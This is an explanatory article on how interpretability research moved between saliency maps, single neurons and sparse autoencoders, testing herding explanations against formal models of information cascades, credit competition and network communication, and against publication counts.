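# Herding on methods in interpretability research, and how fields leave a dominant technique

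## The methods in order, and what counts as herding

Interpretability is the part of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs. Developers design a training process that sets the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what it does. The field exists because nobody writes down the resulting procedure, and in most cases nobody knows what it is.

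*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists uses for such knowledge. Developers could watch a model's internal state for signs of dangerous behaviour, alter the parts responsible, and predict how the model will act in untested situations. Scientists might also learn from it, since a network that predicts protein structures better than any human-made tool probably represents something about proteins that biologists do not know. The review defines understanding a network's decision-making as knowing enough about its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that pursues this understanding by reverse-engineering a network's internal parts and how they interact.

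Interpretability researchers have moved from saliency maps to single neurons and then to sparse autoencoders. Since 2025 they have been moving again, partly back to neurons. They disagree about how much these changes were due to evidence rather than to researchers following each other.

### The main methods

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer holds many hidden units, or neurons. A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum, often the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The result is a single number, the neuron's activation. The activations of a layer form a vector, a list of numbers that changes with every input.

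A saliency map is a picture marking the parts of an input that most affect a network's output. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, derived theirs from a simple case. Suppose an image classifier computed its score for a class c as a weighted sum of the pixels, S_c(I) = w·I + b. The size of each weight would then show how much each pixel mattered. A deep network is far from linear, but close to one particular image I₀ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the gradient of the class score with respect to the image:

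w = ∂S_c/∂I, evaluated at I = I₀

Each pixel's brightness in the map is the absolute value of w at that pixel, or the largest absolute value across the colour channels. The calculation takes one backward pass through the network and needs no labels beyond those already used in training. Simonyan and colleagues entered a version of it in a 2013 contest for locating objects in photographs and got 46.4% error. That was worse than the 29.9% of the winner, which had supervision for that task, but better than the 50.0% of their own fully supervised entry the year before.

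A map of this kind describes one class score near one image. It doesn't explain how the network gets from the image to the score, and a plausible-looking map could reflect the edges in the photograph more than anything the network has learned. Researchers can guard against this with a randomization test, which checks whether the method's output changes when they randomize the network or its training labels.

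The study of neurons starts inside the network. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, picked a unit and searched for the input that most excites it:

x_max = the input x, of a fixed size, for which the activation a_i(x) is largest

The search begins with a starting image and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to raise the activation, while the network's weights stay fixed. A researcher can instead search a dataset for the real images that produce the highest activation. Either way, the researcher looks at the results and guesses what the neuron detects. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) traces the idea to neuroscience, where experimenters look for the stimuli that make a brain cell fire. The method gave appealing results in image networks. Google Research's *Feature Visualization*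 (2017) describes a progression through the layers of one network, from edges to textures, patterns and parts of objects.

But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The best-known example, in the image network InceptionV1, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

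### Superposition, and the case for looking past neurons

The leading explanation for such neurons was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. A direction is a pattern across many activations, and researchers call it a feature when they take it to stand for one concept. A single neuron is a special case, a direction along one axis.

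A two-concept example shows how the storage can work. Let x₁ and x₂ be the strengths of two concepts, never negative and usually zero, and let a single number hold both as h = x₁ − x₂. ReLU(h) then gives the first strength and ReLU(−h) the second, and both are exact unless the two concepts are present together. Such errors are rare when the concepts are rare. If each concept appears independently in 1% of inputs, both appear together in 1 in 10,000.

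In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that networks can learn this trick through training alone. They trained very small networks to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions (h = Wx) and then recover them (x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)), weighting errors on important features more heavily. With two dimensions and five features that were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important features and dropped the other three. When the team made the features rare, the network stored more than two, at angles that overlapped. In a version with twenty features and five dimensions, the extra features first appeared in pairs pointing in opposite directions, as in h = x₁ − x₂. A network without the ReLU never stored extra features. The experiment established that superposition can occur in networks built to make it possible, but Elhage and colleagues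 wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

If real networks do work this way, then someone studying neurons one at a time is studying mixtures, and it makes more sense to look for the underlying directions. An alternative was to train networks without superposition. Bricken and colleagues tried this, even letting only one neuron fire at a time, but the neurons stayed polysemantic. They explained the result with a network of one on-off neuron and four equally common features, each calling for a different next word. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model can't distinguish the other three, and its average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for two features, the model can always narrow the next word to two options, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron. Because this network has a polysemantic neuron without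 superposition, the example also weakens the inference, easy to make at the time, that polysemantic neurons are a sign of superposition.

### Sparse autoencoders, probes and steering

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to rebuild the activations of the first from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary of features. For an activation vector x it computes

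h = f(W_E(x − b) + c)

x′ = W_D h + b

Here W_E and W_D are matrices of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and f is the ReLU or something like it. The list h is usually much longer than x. Each column of W_D is a direction in the original network's activations, a candidate feature, and the matching entry of h gives how strongly that feature is present. Training makes two things small at once:

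loss = ‖x − x′‖² + λ Σ|h_i|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second pushes most entries of h to zero, and λ sets its weight, so a larger λ gives fewer active entries and a less accurate reconstruction. The original network stays frozen during training. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes two ways to find out what a feature stands for: researchers collect the inputs that activate it most, or they intervene along its direction. Researchers used the first method to study neurons before they applied it to features.

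Bricken and colleagues applied an SAE to a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion activation vectors and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. They chose an SAE over more powerful algorithms for the same mathematical problem, partly because an SAE copes better with very large datasets. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the model itself has no means of using. Machine learning researchers can usually tell whether a method works from one easily measured number, but after a long search for such a number the team had "yet to find anything satisfactory". They chose to train on 8 billion vectors partly because the features looked sharper to them with more data.

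SAEs appealed to researchers for more than their tidier units. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), by Cunningham and colleagues, mentions the hope of "enumerative safety", which means having a complete list of a model's features and using it to guarantee that the model will not, for example, deceive people. The method also needed no labelled data and took far less computing power than training the model.

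The underlying idea predates 2023. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) traces it back through a series of studies on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that older language software used to represent words. In one 2015 study, people had to pick out the word that did not belong in a group. They were right 57% of the time when the groups came from raw embeddings and 71% when they came from sparse ones. A sparse autoencoder for word embeddings followed in 2017.

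Probes work in the opposite order. With an SAE, researchers learn the directions first and try to name them afterwards. With a probe they choose the concept first, collect examples with and without it, and train a simple classifier on the network's activations to tell the two apart:

p = σ(w·x + b)

The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, so p is an estimated probability that the concept is present. A probe takes little compute to train, but it finds only the concept it was trained to find, and Sharkey and colleagues caution that probes detect correlations. A probe can succeed on information in the activations that the network never uses.

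Steering means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations. In the simplest form a researcher picks a direction d and adds some amount α of it while the model runs:

x_new = x + αd

The direction d may be a column of an SAE's W_D, the weights w of a probe, or the difference between the average activations on two sets of texts. Besides its practical use, steering tests a causal claim. If d represents politeness, adding it should make the output more polite.

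All these methods need baselines, the simpler or less resource-intensive methods that a new method has to beat. For steering, an obvious baseline is to ask the model for the behaviour in plain words. For an SAE used to detect a concept, an obvious baseline is a probe.

### Dates

- December 2013: Simonyan and colleagues publish the gradient saliency map. A month earlier Zeiler and Fergus had released *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), with a way of showing which inputs excite the parts of an image network.
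- November 2017: the journal Distill publishes *Feature Visualization* (2017), which names two main threads in the young field: feature visualization, meaning the study of what parts of a network respond to, and attribution, the family that includes saliency maps.
- 2018: researchers run randomization tests on saliency maps, and some popular kinds fail.
- 2020: Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues publish *Zoom In*, a programme for reading image networks through their neurons and the connections between them.
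- September 2022: Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, demonstrate superposition in toy models.
- September and October 2023: Cunningham and colleagues, then Bricken and colleagues, report interpretable SAE features in language models.
- May 2024: Anthropic researchers extract SAE features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.
- March 2025: the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, publishes negative results for SAEs on practical tasks.
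- 1 December 2025: Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and others on that team announce in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they have turned from ambitious reverse engineering to directly solving safety problems.
- May 2026: Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to put an activation into words and another to rebuild the activation from the words.
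- 2026: Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation and that researchers can study neurons directly after all.
- 3 December 2026: Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining networks and towards work likely to help AI safety at once or within 6 to 18 months.

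### Telling herding from justified convergence

When most of a field takes up one method within a year or two, this may be justified convergence, in which many researchers choose the method because the evidence favours it. Or it may be herding, which means adopting or dropping a method because others do, beyond what the shared evidence supports. The difference lies in the reasons for the choice, so the method's later success or failure doesn't show which one occurred. Even rational people can herd. In an information cascade, they copy earlier choices and ignore their own evidence, so many people's choices may rest on what the first few saw.

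Reasons are hard to observe, but herding should leave three signs that anyone can check against the public record.

One sign of herding, which can be checked from dates, is that most people took up a method before anyone had compared it with a decent baseline on the same task. Some delay is normal, since a few people have to try a method before anyone can compare it. It is harder to excuse a field that is mostly committed before the first fair comparison.

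Prominent groups' choices influenced what researchers worked on more than results did. The clearest evidence would be two similar findings, one from an outsider and one from a famous laboratory, where only the laboratory's finding changed what people worked on. Such findings rarely match exactly. A large company can run experiments on models that a university group cannot access, and in that case its results deserve some of the extra weight they receive.

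Researchers abandoned the method abruptly and for more uses than the results warranted. A negative result applies to the tasks, models and versions of a method that were tested. If SAEs do worse than probes at detecting a known concept, that is a reason to stop using them as detectors, but it matters much less for using them to find concepts nobody thought to look for. If researchers drop both uses within the same few months, something besides the result probably influenced them, unless a better tool for finding unknown concepts arrived at about the same time.

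None of these signs proves herding, because a field can also move together for innocent reasons. One is new evidence that everybody sees. Interpretability researchers read the same few papers, often within days of release, and if a paper gives good grounds for switching, researchers judging independently would switch at the same time. Whether such a switch was herding depends on how strong those grounds were, given what was known at the time.

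Shared tools also save work and money. Once one group has built a large dictionary of features or written reliable code, everyone else can build on it. When Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, described an improved way of reading out the concepts in a model's intermediate layers, they also released the code, the fitted readers and an interactive demonstration. A student with a small budget and six months may do well to use existing tools, even if they think another method is equally promising. Choosing a method to save work and money can leave a field just as concentrated as imitation would.

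The systems under study also changed. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) recounts that mechanistic interpretability began with vision models and that many of its researchers later turned to transformers, the design behind modern language models. The questions changed too. Sharkey and colleagues describe earlier work on why a model made a particular decision and later work on how a model solves a whole class of problems. A saliency map is at least an attempt to answer the first question, but it doesn't address the second. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues could point to many clean neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, but such neurons appeared to be rare in large language models. Researchers who gave up on neurons when they moved from images to text may simply have been responding to what the tools of the day showed them. Cammarata now says those tools were poor and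 that neurons in current language models are mostly readable. If he is right, and this also holds for the older models, those researchers misread a real observation, which is a different mistake from copying one another.

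## Formal models of why researchers crowd onto one method

A field can crowd onto one method even when all its researchers are honest and careful. Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of how this happens, and the sociologist Joan Fujimura gave another explanation after studying cancer research. The explanations differ in what they assume about what researchers know, what they want and what would make them abandon a method, so a field's history can be evidence for one explanation over another.

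### Information cascades

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) begins with 100 people choosing between two restaurants. Everyone knows that restaurant A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person also has a private hint, and all the hints are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of the hints favour B, but the one person whose hint favours A arrives first and chooses A. The second person can work out the first person's hint. It cancels her own, so she falls back on the 51% and chooses A too. She would have chosen A whatever her hint, so the third person learns nothing from her choice. The third person is therefore in the same position as the second, and so is everyone after them. All 100 end up at A, although their combined hints make it practically certain that B is better.

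Everyone in this story reasons correctly. The second person does the best she can for herself, but everyone behind her loses the benefit of her hint, a loss Banerjee calls the "herd externality". If she had followed her hint, the third person and everyone after would have gone to B.

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) calculates how often such crowds go wrong. In its simplest model, people decide one at a time whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private signal that is right with probability p, sees earlier people's choices but not their signals, and tosses a coin if the evidence is evenly balanced. In research, the signal might come from spending a few weeks trying out a method, and the choice might be whether to build a project on it.

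Suppose the method is good and p = 0.7. The first person follows his signal. The second person does the same as the first if her signal agrees with his choice, and tosses a coin if it doesn't. The chance that both adopt is

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 × ½ = 0.595

and the chance that both reject is

0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 × ½ = 0.195

In the remaining 21% of cases they disagree, their choices cancel out, and the third person starts afresh. But if they agree, the third person copies them even against her own signal, and so does everyone after her. The crowd therefore settles on the wrong option with probability

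0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595) ≈ 0.25

Adding more people doesn't help. If 25 people revealed their signals and took a majority vote instead, they would be wrong less than 2% of the time. Cascades start quickly, and the chance that none has begun after ten people is 0.21⁵, or about 0.04%.

A slightly better-informed leader can leave later people worse off. If the first person's signal is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%, the second person always defers to the first, and the crowd is wrong 29% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that later people would do better with a leader slightly less reliable than themselves, because the second person would then use her own signal. This is a reason to pay attention to who moves first in a field with a few prominent laboratories.

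Cascades are also easy to break, because many people can adopt a method on very little evidence. In the example, two adoptions raise the odds that the method is good from even to about 3 to 1, and a thousand more don't change them. Someone whose own signal is unfavourable still puts the odds at 1.3 to 1, so she adopts. Suppose somebody then publishes a credible test that goes against the method, and such tests are right only 60% of the time, less often than a private signal. The public odds fall to about 2 to 1. An unfavourable private signal now takes them below even, so the next person acts on her own signal, which ends the cascade. A test would have to be right about 88% of the time to turn everyone against the method at once, whatever their own signals.

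With more public tests, the crowd is more likely to be on the correct option. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how often this would be true by the 1,000th person if each person's private signal were right 75% of the time. The crowd would be correct 81% of the time with no public tests, 86% with an average of one test per 1,000 people, and 98% with an average of ten.

Bikhchandani and colleagues use tonsillectomy as a medical example. Doctors performed it on millions of children for decades without controlled studies. In 1938, some English regions operated at half the national rate and others at three times the national rate, and the only explanation anyone could find was differences in medical opinion. This pattern would be expected if doctors copied the early adopters around them. Bikhchandani and colleagues expect something similar with scientific theories. Even physicists can't check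 the evidence for every major theory, so the reputation of a theory's first supporters should affect how many others accept it.

The model fits science imperfectly, though, because it assumes that people see each other's choices but not the evidence behind them. If they also saw the evidence, unfavourable results would accumulate until people changed their minds. Researchers publish much of their evidence, so a cascade among them requires some of it to stay private, such as failed trials that nobody writes up.

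Whether choices are all-or-nothing also matters. Banerjee points out that if people could vary the size of their commitment, others could often infer their evidence from it, and there would be no need for herding. Chari and Kehoe (2002), in *On the Robustness of Herds*, reply that herds can still form in this case if the model does not fix the order in which people act. A researcher can split a week between two methods, but colleagues mostly see the finished paper, which is closer to an all-or-nothing choice.

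Real people may also reason less well than the people in these models. *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings* (2010) considers people who forget that those before them were copying too. They count the same early signals repeatedly and become completely confident even when they are wrong. Their minds should be much harder to change than those of a rational crowd, since a single weak test would hardly affect their confidence.

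Banerjee's full model has many options, only one of which is right, and some people have no signal. If half the people have a signal and half the signals are right, his formula gives a one-in-three chance that nobody picks the right option, however large the population. He also considered a larger reward for whoever finds the right option first, and gave academia as an example. Such a reward makes people more willing to follow their own signals, but they still join a large enough crowd.

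### Competition for credit

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Kitcher (1990) asked how a community should divide its members between methods, and what might lead them to divide that way. In his model, nobody has private information and everyone agrees which method looks better. If they all choose it, nobody works on the other method, which may turn out to be needed.

Kitcher supposes that a method's chance of success rises with the number of people n working on it, but by less with each extra person:

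chance = p(1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the chance of success with unlimited effort, and k determines how quickly effort pays off. Take 20 researchers and two routes to a solution, at most one of which is right. Let k be ¼ for both, with p = 0.6 for the first route and p = 0.3 for the second. Both routes can't succeed, so the chances add up. With n people on the first route, the chance that somebody finds the solution is

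0.6(1 − e^(−n/4)) + 0.3(1 − e^(−(20−n)/4))

With everybody on the first route, this comes to 0.60. Kitcher's formula for the best split is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

where N is the total number of researchers. It gives 11.4, and the best whole-number split is 11 and 9, with a 0.83 chance of success. The first route is twice as promising, but it is nearly saturated by then, and a ninth person on the second route adds more than a twelfth on the first.

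Now suppose the researchers don't care about the community's chances and only want the prize for solving the problem. If a route succeeds, everyone working on it has an equal chance of winning.

| Researchers on first and second route | Chance that somebody succeeds | Each person's chance of the prize, first route | Each person's chance of the prize, second route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 0 | 0.60 | 3.0% | 6.6% for the first to switch |
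| 15 and 5 | 0.80 | 3.9% | 4.3% |
| 11 and 9 | 0.83 | 5.1% | 3.0% |

When everyone is on the first route, the first person to leave more than doubles her chance of the prize. Others follow until 15 researchers are on the first route and 5 are on the second. At that point, switching to the second route would lower a researcher's chance from 3.91% to 3.88%. The community gets most of the benefit of the best split, with a 0.80 chance of success instead of 0.83, although nobody was aiming for that. Kitcher concludes that researchers who want fame can sometimes serve science better than researchers who each pursue the method most likely to be right.

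Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, applied this kind of reasoning to an actual institution, the priority rule. Whoever makes a discovery first gets the credit, and others get little or nothing, however close they were. Strevens sees the rule as a way of allocating researchers among programmes, and argues that it works especially well when a second success would benefit society little, as is often true of discoveries.

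Fifteen people is still more than the ideal eleven. *Herding and the quest for credit* (Strevens, 2013) uses "herding" for any outcome where a programme has many more researchers than the ideal number. Because this definition depends only on the outcome, a community can meet it without any imitation. That would happen in a more lopsided version of this example, where everybody knows the odds and acts on them. So a count showing that most researchers use one method can't establish that they copied each other.

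Competition for credit protects variety only if, among other conditions, researchers believe the neglected route has a reasonable chance. If all 20 researchers are on the first route and think that p for the second is below about 0.13, nobody gains by switching. Yet even at 0.13, the best split would put seven of them on the second route. An information cascade that gives a method an undeservedly bad reputation could therefore remove the incentive to work on it.

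Another condition is that one person can make useful progress alone. Kitcher also considered methods that need a critical mass, where the chance of success starts low, rises steeply and then levels off. Suppose that each route reaches its full promise with six people, and that below this the chance is

p(n²/12 − n³/108)

With all 20 researchers on the first route, each has a 3% chance of the prize. Someone who switches to the second route alone has only a 2.2% chance, so nobody switches. But two people who switch together have a 3.9% chance each. Others then improve their chances by joining them, until about six people are on the second route and the community's chance of success reaches 90%. Kitcher took this as an argument for laboratory heads who can move a whole group at once. It also means a large laboratory that changes direction can revive a neglected method when no student could have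 done so alone.

Kitcher also assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer. That holds for his example, the structure of a molecule, but it is doubtful for interpretability, where Bricken and colleagues could not find a satisfactory measure of whether their features were good. If nobody can tell who has succeeded, credit may go to whoever first publishes something attractive. Romero (2017), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, objects that the case for the priority rule depends on findings being replicable, and argues that the rule discourages replication. The rule may also discourage researchers from comparing a popular method with a baseline, because they would be checking someone else's discovery.

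People also differ in how much risk they will take. Weisberg (2013), in *Modeling herding behavior and its risks*, attributes herding in science to reluctance to take research risks and finds it surprisingly persistent. In Weisberg's models, rewarding risky research had a small but significant effect on the community's progress. The prize in Kitcher's example may be a poor guide to the behaviour of a student who needs a publication within a year and would value a safe result more than a 4% chance of great credit.

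### Communication between researchers

Researchers can also go wrong together when they share all their evidence. *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (Zollman, 2007) showed this with computer simulations of a model that two economists had devised. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) explains the model with the example of doctors choosing between two drugs.

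In the model, the old drug works 50% of the time, and every doctor knows this. The new one works 50.1% of the time, but the doctors know only that its rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief that the new drug is better and gives 1,000 patients whichever drug she favours. She then updates her belief using her own results and those of her contacts, following Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The doctors repeat this until they all use the old drug or are all nearly certain that the new one is better.

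Only doctors who use the new drug learn anything about it. A batch of a thousand patients is a small sample for such a tiny difference, so by chance the new drug will do worse than 50% in about 46% of batches. If the early batches are unlucky and everyone sees them, all the doctors may return to the old drug, and then there will be no new results to correct their mistake. If the doctors have fewer contacts, some of them won't see the unlucky results, so they will keep using the new drug and may persuade the others later.

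Zollman compared groups of three to ten people in several arrangements, including a ring, where each person has two contacts, and a complete network, where everyone is in contact with everyone else. Groups with more connections agreed sooner but were more often wrong. In a 2010 version, he found that stubbornness can also protect a group from agreeing on the wrong answer, since people with extreme starting beliefs keep testing an option after others would have given up. But people who are both stubborn and poorly connected may never agree. Groups benefit from transient diversity, which is disagreement that lasts long enough for people to test the alternatives and then ends.

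Rosenstock and colleagues reran the simulations with a wider range of parameter values and found that the advantage of having fewer contacts was often tiny or absent. In groups of six with 1,000 trials per round, the ring beat the complete network by only about 2 percentage points when the better option worked 51% of the time, and there was effectively no difference at 53%. The advantage shrinks because misleading results become rarer as the gap between the options' success rates grows. About 25% of 1,000-trial batches would favor the worse option at 51%, compared with only about 3% at 53%.

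Larger groups also had less to gain from isolation. With 100 people and Zollman's original 50.1% success rate for the better method, the complete network reached the right answer in 99.12% of runs and the ring in all of them. But the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the complete network. Smaller batches of data increased the ring's advantage in accuracy, because small samples mislead more often.

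Other changes to the model reverse the result, so that more contact helps. Rosenstock and colleagues describe this happening in one study where people sometimes tried the option they thought was worse, and in another where some people pushed a view regardless of the evidence. A real community would have to know which case it was in before it could use these results as advice, and it can't know in advance how different its methods are, since that is what it is trying to find out.

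Rosenstock and colleagues called reducing contact "a robustly poor recommendation" in the abstract of their 2016 draft, but the phrase is missing from the published abstract. There is still a good practical objection to reducing contact, since collecting more data or bringing in more people improves accuracy without such a loss of speed. Rosenstock and colleagues accept that transient diversity helps, because that finding holds up across many models. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* reaches a similar conclusion in a review of problem-solving in groups. It argues that factors as different as force of habit, errors in passing on information and sparse social networks can all help groups by keeping several solutions under consideration for longer.

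Interpretability researchers read much the same papers, so they resemble the complete network more than the ring. Whether this does harm depends on how hard it is to tell which method is better. If one method clearly performs worse than a baseline, close contact spreads that result faster. If two methods are nearly equal and the early experiments are small, one unlucky result could end work on the better one. Everyone would be following the shared evidence, so this would not be herding as defined here. Their mistake would be to stop collecting evidence on the method they abandoned.

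### Methods that come with tools

Fujimura's explanation concerns the daily work of running a laboratory. In *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988), she asked why so many cancer researchers from different specialities turned to oncogenes in the early 1980s. Oncogenes are genes that can help make a cell cancerous when they mutate or become too active. She defined a bandwagon as large numbers of people, laboratories and organisations committing their resources to one approach.

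Fujimura's answer was that the theory came in a package with standard tools. The theory held that changes in normal genes lie behind many kinds of cancer, and it was general enough for specialists to connect it to what they already studied. The tools were techniques for cutting, copying and reading DNA, which had recently become routine enough for newcomers to learn quickly. The package made problems "doable", in her word, because a laboratory that adopted it knew what experiment to do next, could train students to do it, and could describe the work in terms that funders understood.

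A researcher can join such a bandwagon without believing that the theory is more likely to be true than its rivals. Her choice makes the package more attractive to others, because they gain another person to share techniques with and another laboratory that might hire people who know them.

Fujimura offered no equations, but economists have studied the same feedback as increasing returns. Banerjee reports that increasing returns strengthen herding and, when strong enough, lead everybody to choose the same option. Crowds formed this way are also much more stable than information cascades. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that when each new follower makes an option more worthwhile for the next, the crowd becomes harder to break up the longer it lasts, and a better technology can disappear.

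Fujimura's evidence comes from one field, where a bandwagon did form. It shows in detail how a package can attract researchers, but not how often a good package fails to attract anyone, or how many of the researchers who joined would have done so for the theory alone. Oncogenes also turned out to be important in cancer, so researchers can join a bandwagon largely for convenience and still be working on the right thing.

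### Telling the explanations apart

A weak negative result can help distinguish these explanations. A rational cascade should break up easily after one, because it rests on little evidence. A crowd held together by tools should mostly stay, because the code still works and the staff still have their training. Strong negative evidence wouldn't separate the explanations, because it would move people quickly under any of them.

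In Kitcher's model, researchers compete for credit, so they have a reason to leave a method as soon as it becomes crowded, even before there is any bad news about it. They should move to methods that few people are using. Researchers in a cascade have no such reason to leave, and when the cascade breaks they may all move to the next popular method together. A field where some ambitious people always work on unfashionable methods therefore looks more like Kitcher's model than a cascade, even if most researchers use the fashionable method.

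Zollman's model gives a reason to check whether anyone kept testing a method after most of the field abandoned it. If a community gave the method up after a few discouraging experiments and nobody ran any more, unlucky early results could have misled everyone, even if they shared their data openly. In interpretability, the question is whether people continued to test neurons after most of the field moved to sparse autoencoders, and whether they used better tools than before.

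The most direct evidence for a cascade would be evidence that researchers got poor results with a method, told nobody, and adopted it anyway because others had. Published papers are unlikely to record this. Interviews and later recollections might, although people looking back on a failed method may remember having more doubts than they had at the time.

To test Fujimura's explanation that tools drive adoption, one can check whether adoption rises when good code comes out, even without new evidence for the method, and whether it rises most among people with little time or money. This test works poorly when a group releases its code and results together, as Ayonrinde and Lindsey did. If the code came out months after the paper, one can more easily see whether adoption followed the paper or the code.

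## What counts of papers and citations show

Publication counts can help show whether researchers dropped one method for another, or whether newcomers mostly chose the new method while others carried on as before. In the first case, the number of papers on the old method should have fallen. In the second, it should have risen along with the number on the new method. However, counts differ a great deal in what they include.

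### Growth of the field

Explainable AI is the usual name for all work on explaining the outputs of AI systems, from saliency maps to mechanistic interpretability. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched Web of Science, a database of scholarly publications, for "explainable artificial intelligence" and found 934 publications for 2022, 1,274 for 2023 and 1,963 for 2024. A search for "mechanistic interpretability" returned 3, 9 and 23. Between 2022 and 2024, the annual count for mechanistic interpretability grew almost eightfold but rose by only 20 publications, while the count for explainable AI roughly doubled, rising by 1,029. They also searched the database Scopus for 2015 to 2025, including preprints, and found notable growth in mechanistic work from 2020.

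Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, tracked topics across 80,814 papers accepted between 2017 and 2025 at five major conferences: NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR (general machine learning), CVPR (computer vision) and ACL (language). Software picked out keywords from the titles and the authors' own keyword lists. Mechanistic interpretability was a keyword of 13 papers in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025.

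The last of those increases is 3.7-fold, but the conferences also accepted 38% more papers in 2025 than in 2024. Mechanistic interpretability's share of all papers rose 2.7-fold, from 0.19% to 0.51%. Surges like this are fairly common in AI. Papers on reasoning grew 4.6-fold in the same year, and papers on language models that look up documents before answering grew 4.4-fold. Of 223 topics with at least ten papers in 2022, 30 had at least tripled in some later year by 2025. Fast growth is therefore weak evidence that interpretability researchers behaved differently from other AI researchers.

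### Whether older methods shrank

Nobody seems to have published a count that follows saliency maps, neurons and sparse autoencoders year by year. The closest substitute is *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. It reports the answers as percentages for two successive years of each conference. The percentages correspond to fractions of small whole numbers, so one can work out approximate numbers of papers from them. The table compares NeurIPS 2023, ICML 2023 and ICLR 2024 with the following year's conferences. A paper can belong to more than one topic.

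| Main topic of paper | Earlier conferences | Following year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All explainability papers | 244 | 370 | +52% |
| Saliency maps and other feature attribution | 44 (18%) | 59 (16%) | +34% |
| Concept-based explanations, including SAEs | 75 (31%) | 117 (32%) | +56% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 41 (17%) | 92 (25%) | +124% |

Feature attribution methods score how much each part of an input contributed to an output. Over these two years, work on them grew, but more slowly than other interpretability research. Attribution papers fell from 21 to 14 at NeurIPS but rose from 9 to 20 at ICML and from 14 to 25 at ICLR.

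The small drop in attribution's overall share could easily be noise. Moshkovitz and colleagues answered 25 randomly chosen questions themselves and agreed with the language model on 88% of them. With so few checks, the true rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. The rise in the mechanistic share is larger and occurred at all three conferences, so it is more likely to be real. The comparison also starts five years after the 2018 randomization tests, so it would miss any fall that came soon after them.

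Older counts show that attribution was once the standard approach. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed papers from 2014 to 2020 and found that the most common type of explanation was a score for how important each input feature was. Jacovi (2023), in *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, collected 5,199 papers published through 2022. Of the ten computer science papers most cited by explainability researchers in that field, seven introduced attribution methods, including the saliency paper by Simonyan and colleagues.

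Jacovi's collection probably over-represents attribution. He began with papers that matched at least two of 20 keywords, then added papers from hand-made lists and from the citations of papers already collected. The keywords included "saliency" and "feature attribution" but nothing about neurons or circuits (groups of connected units that carry out a task together). He also found that explainability research grew especially fast outside its central fields in 2016, 2018 and 2021. If a method became less popular among machine learning specialists but gained users in medicine, counts from machine learning conferences would show only the decline.

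Even within AI, the popularity of a method varies with the systems under study. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked the same questions about small samples of papers from two other conferences. At CVPR 2025, the vision conference, 23% of explainability papers were mainly about attribution and 8% were mechanistic. At ACL 2025, the language conference, the figures were 9% and 27%. This difference fits the innocent explanation that many researchers changed methods because they had moved from images to text. It would also fit if vision and language researchers each copied their own colleagues.

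In the conference data, one technique appears to have replaced another. CVPR papers on neural radiance fields, a way of building three-dimensional scenes from photographs, peaked at 31 in 2023. Their number then fell while papers on Gaussian splatting, a newer technique for the same task, reached about 38 in 2025. Khanbayov and Kurban found no comparable topic declining as mechanistic interpretability grew.

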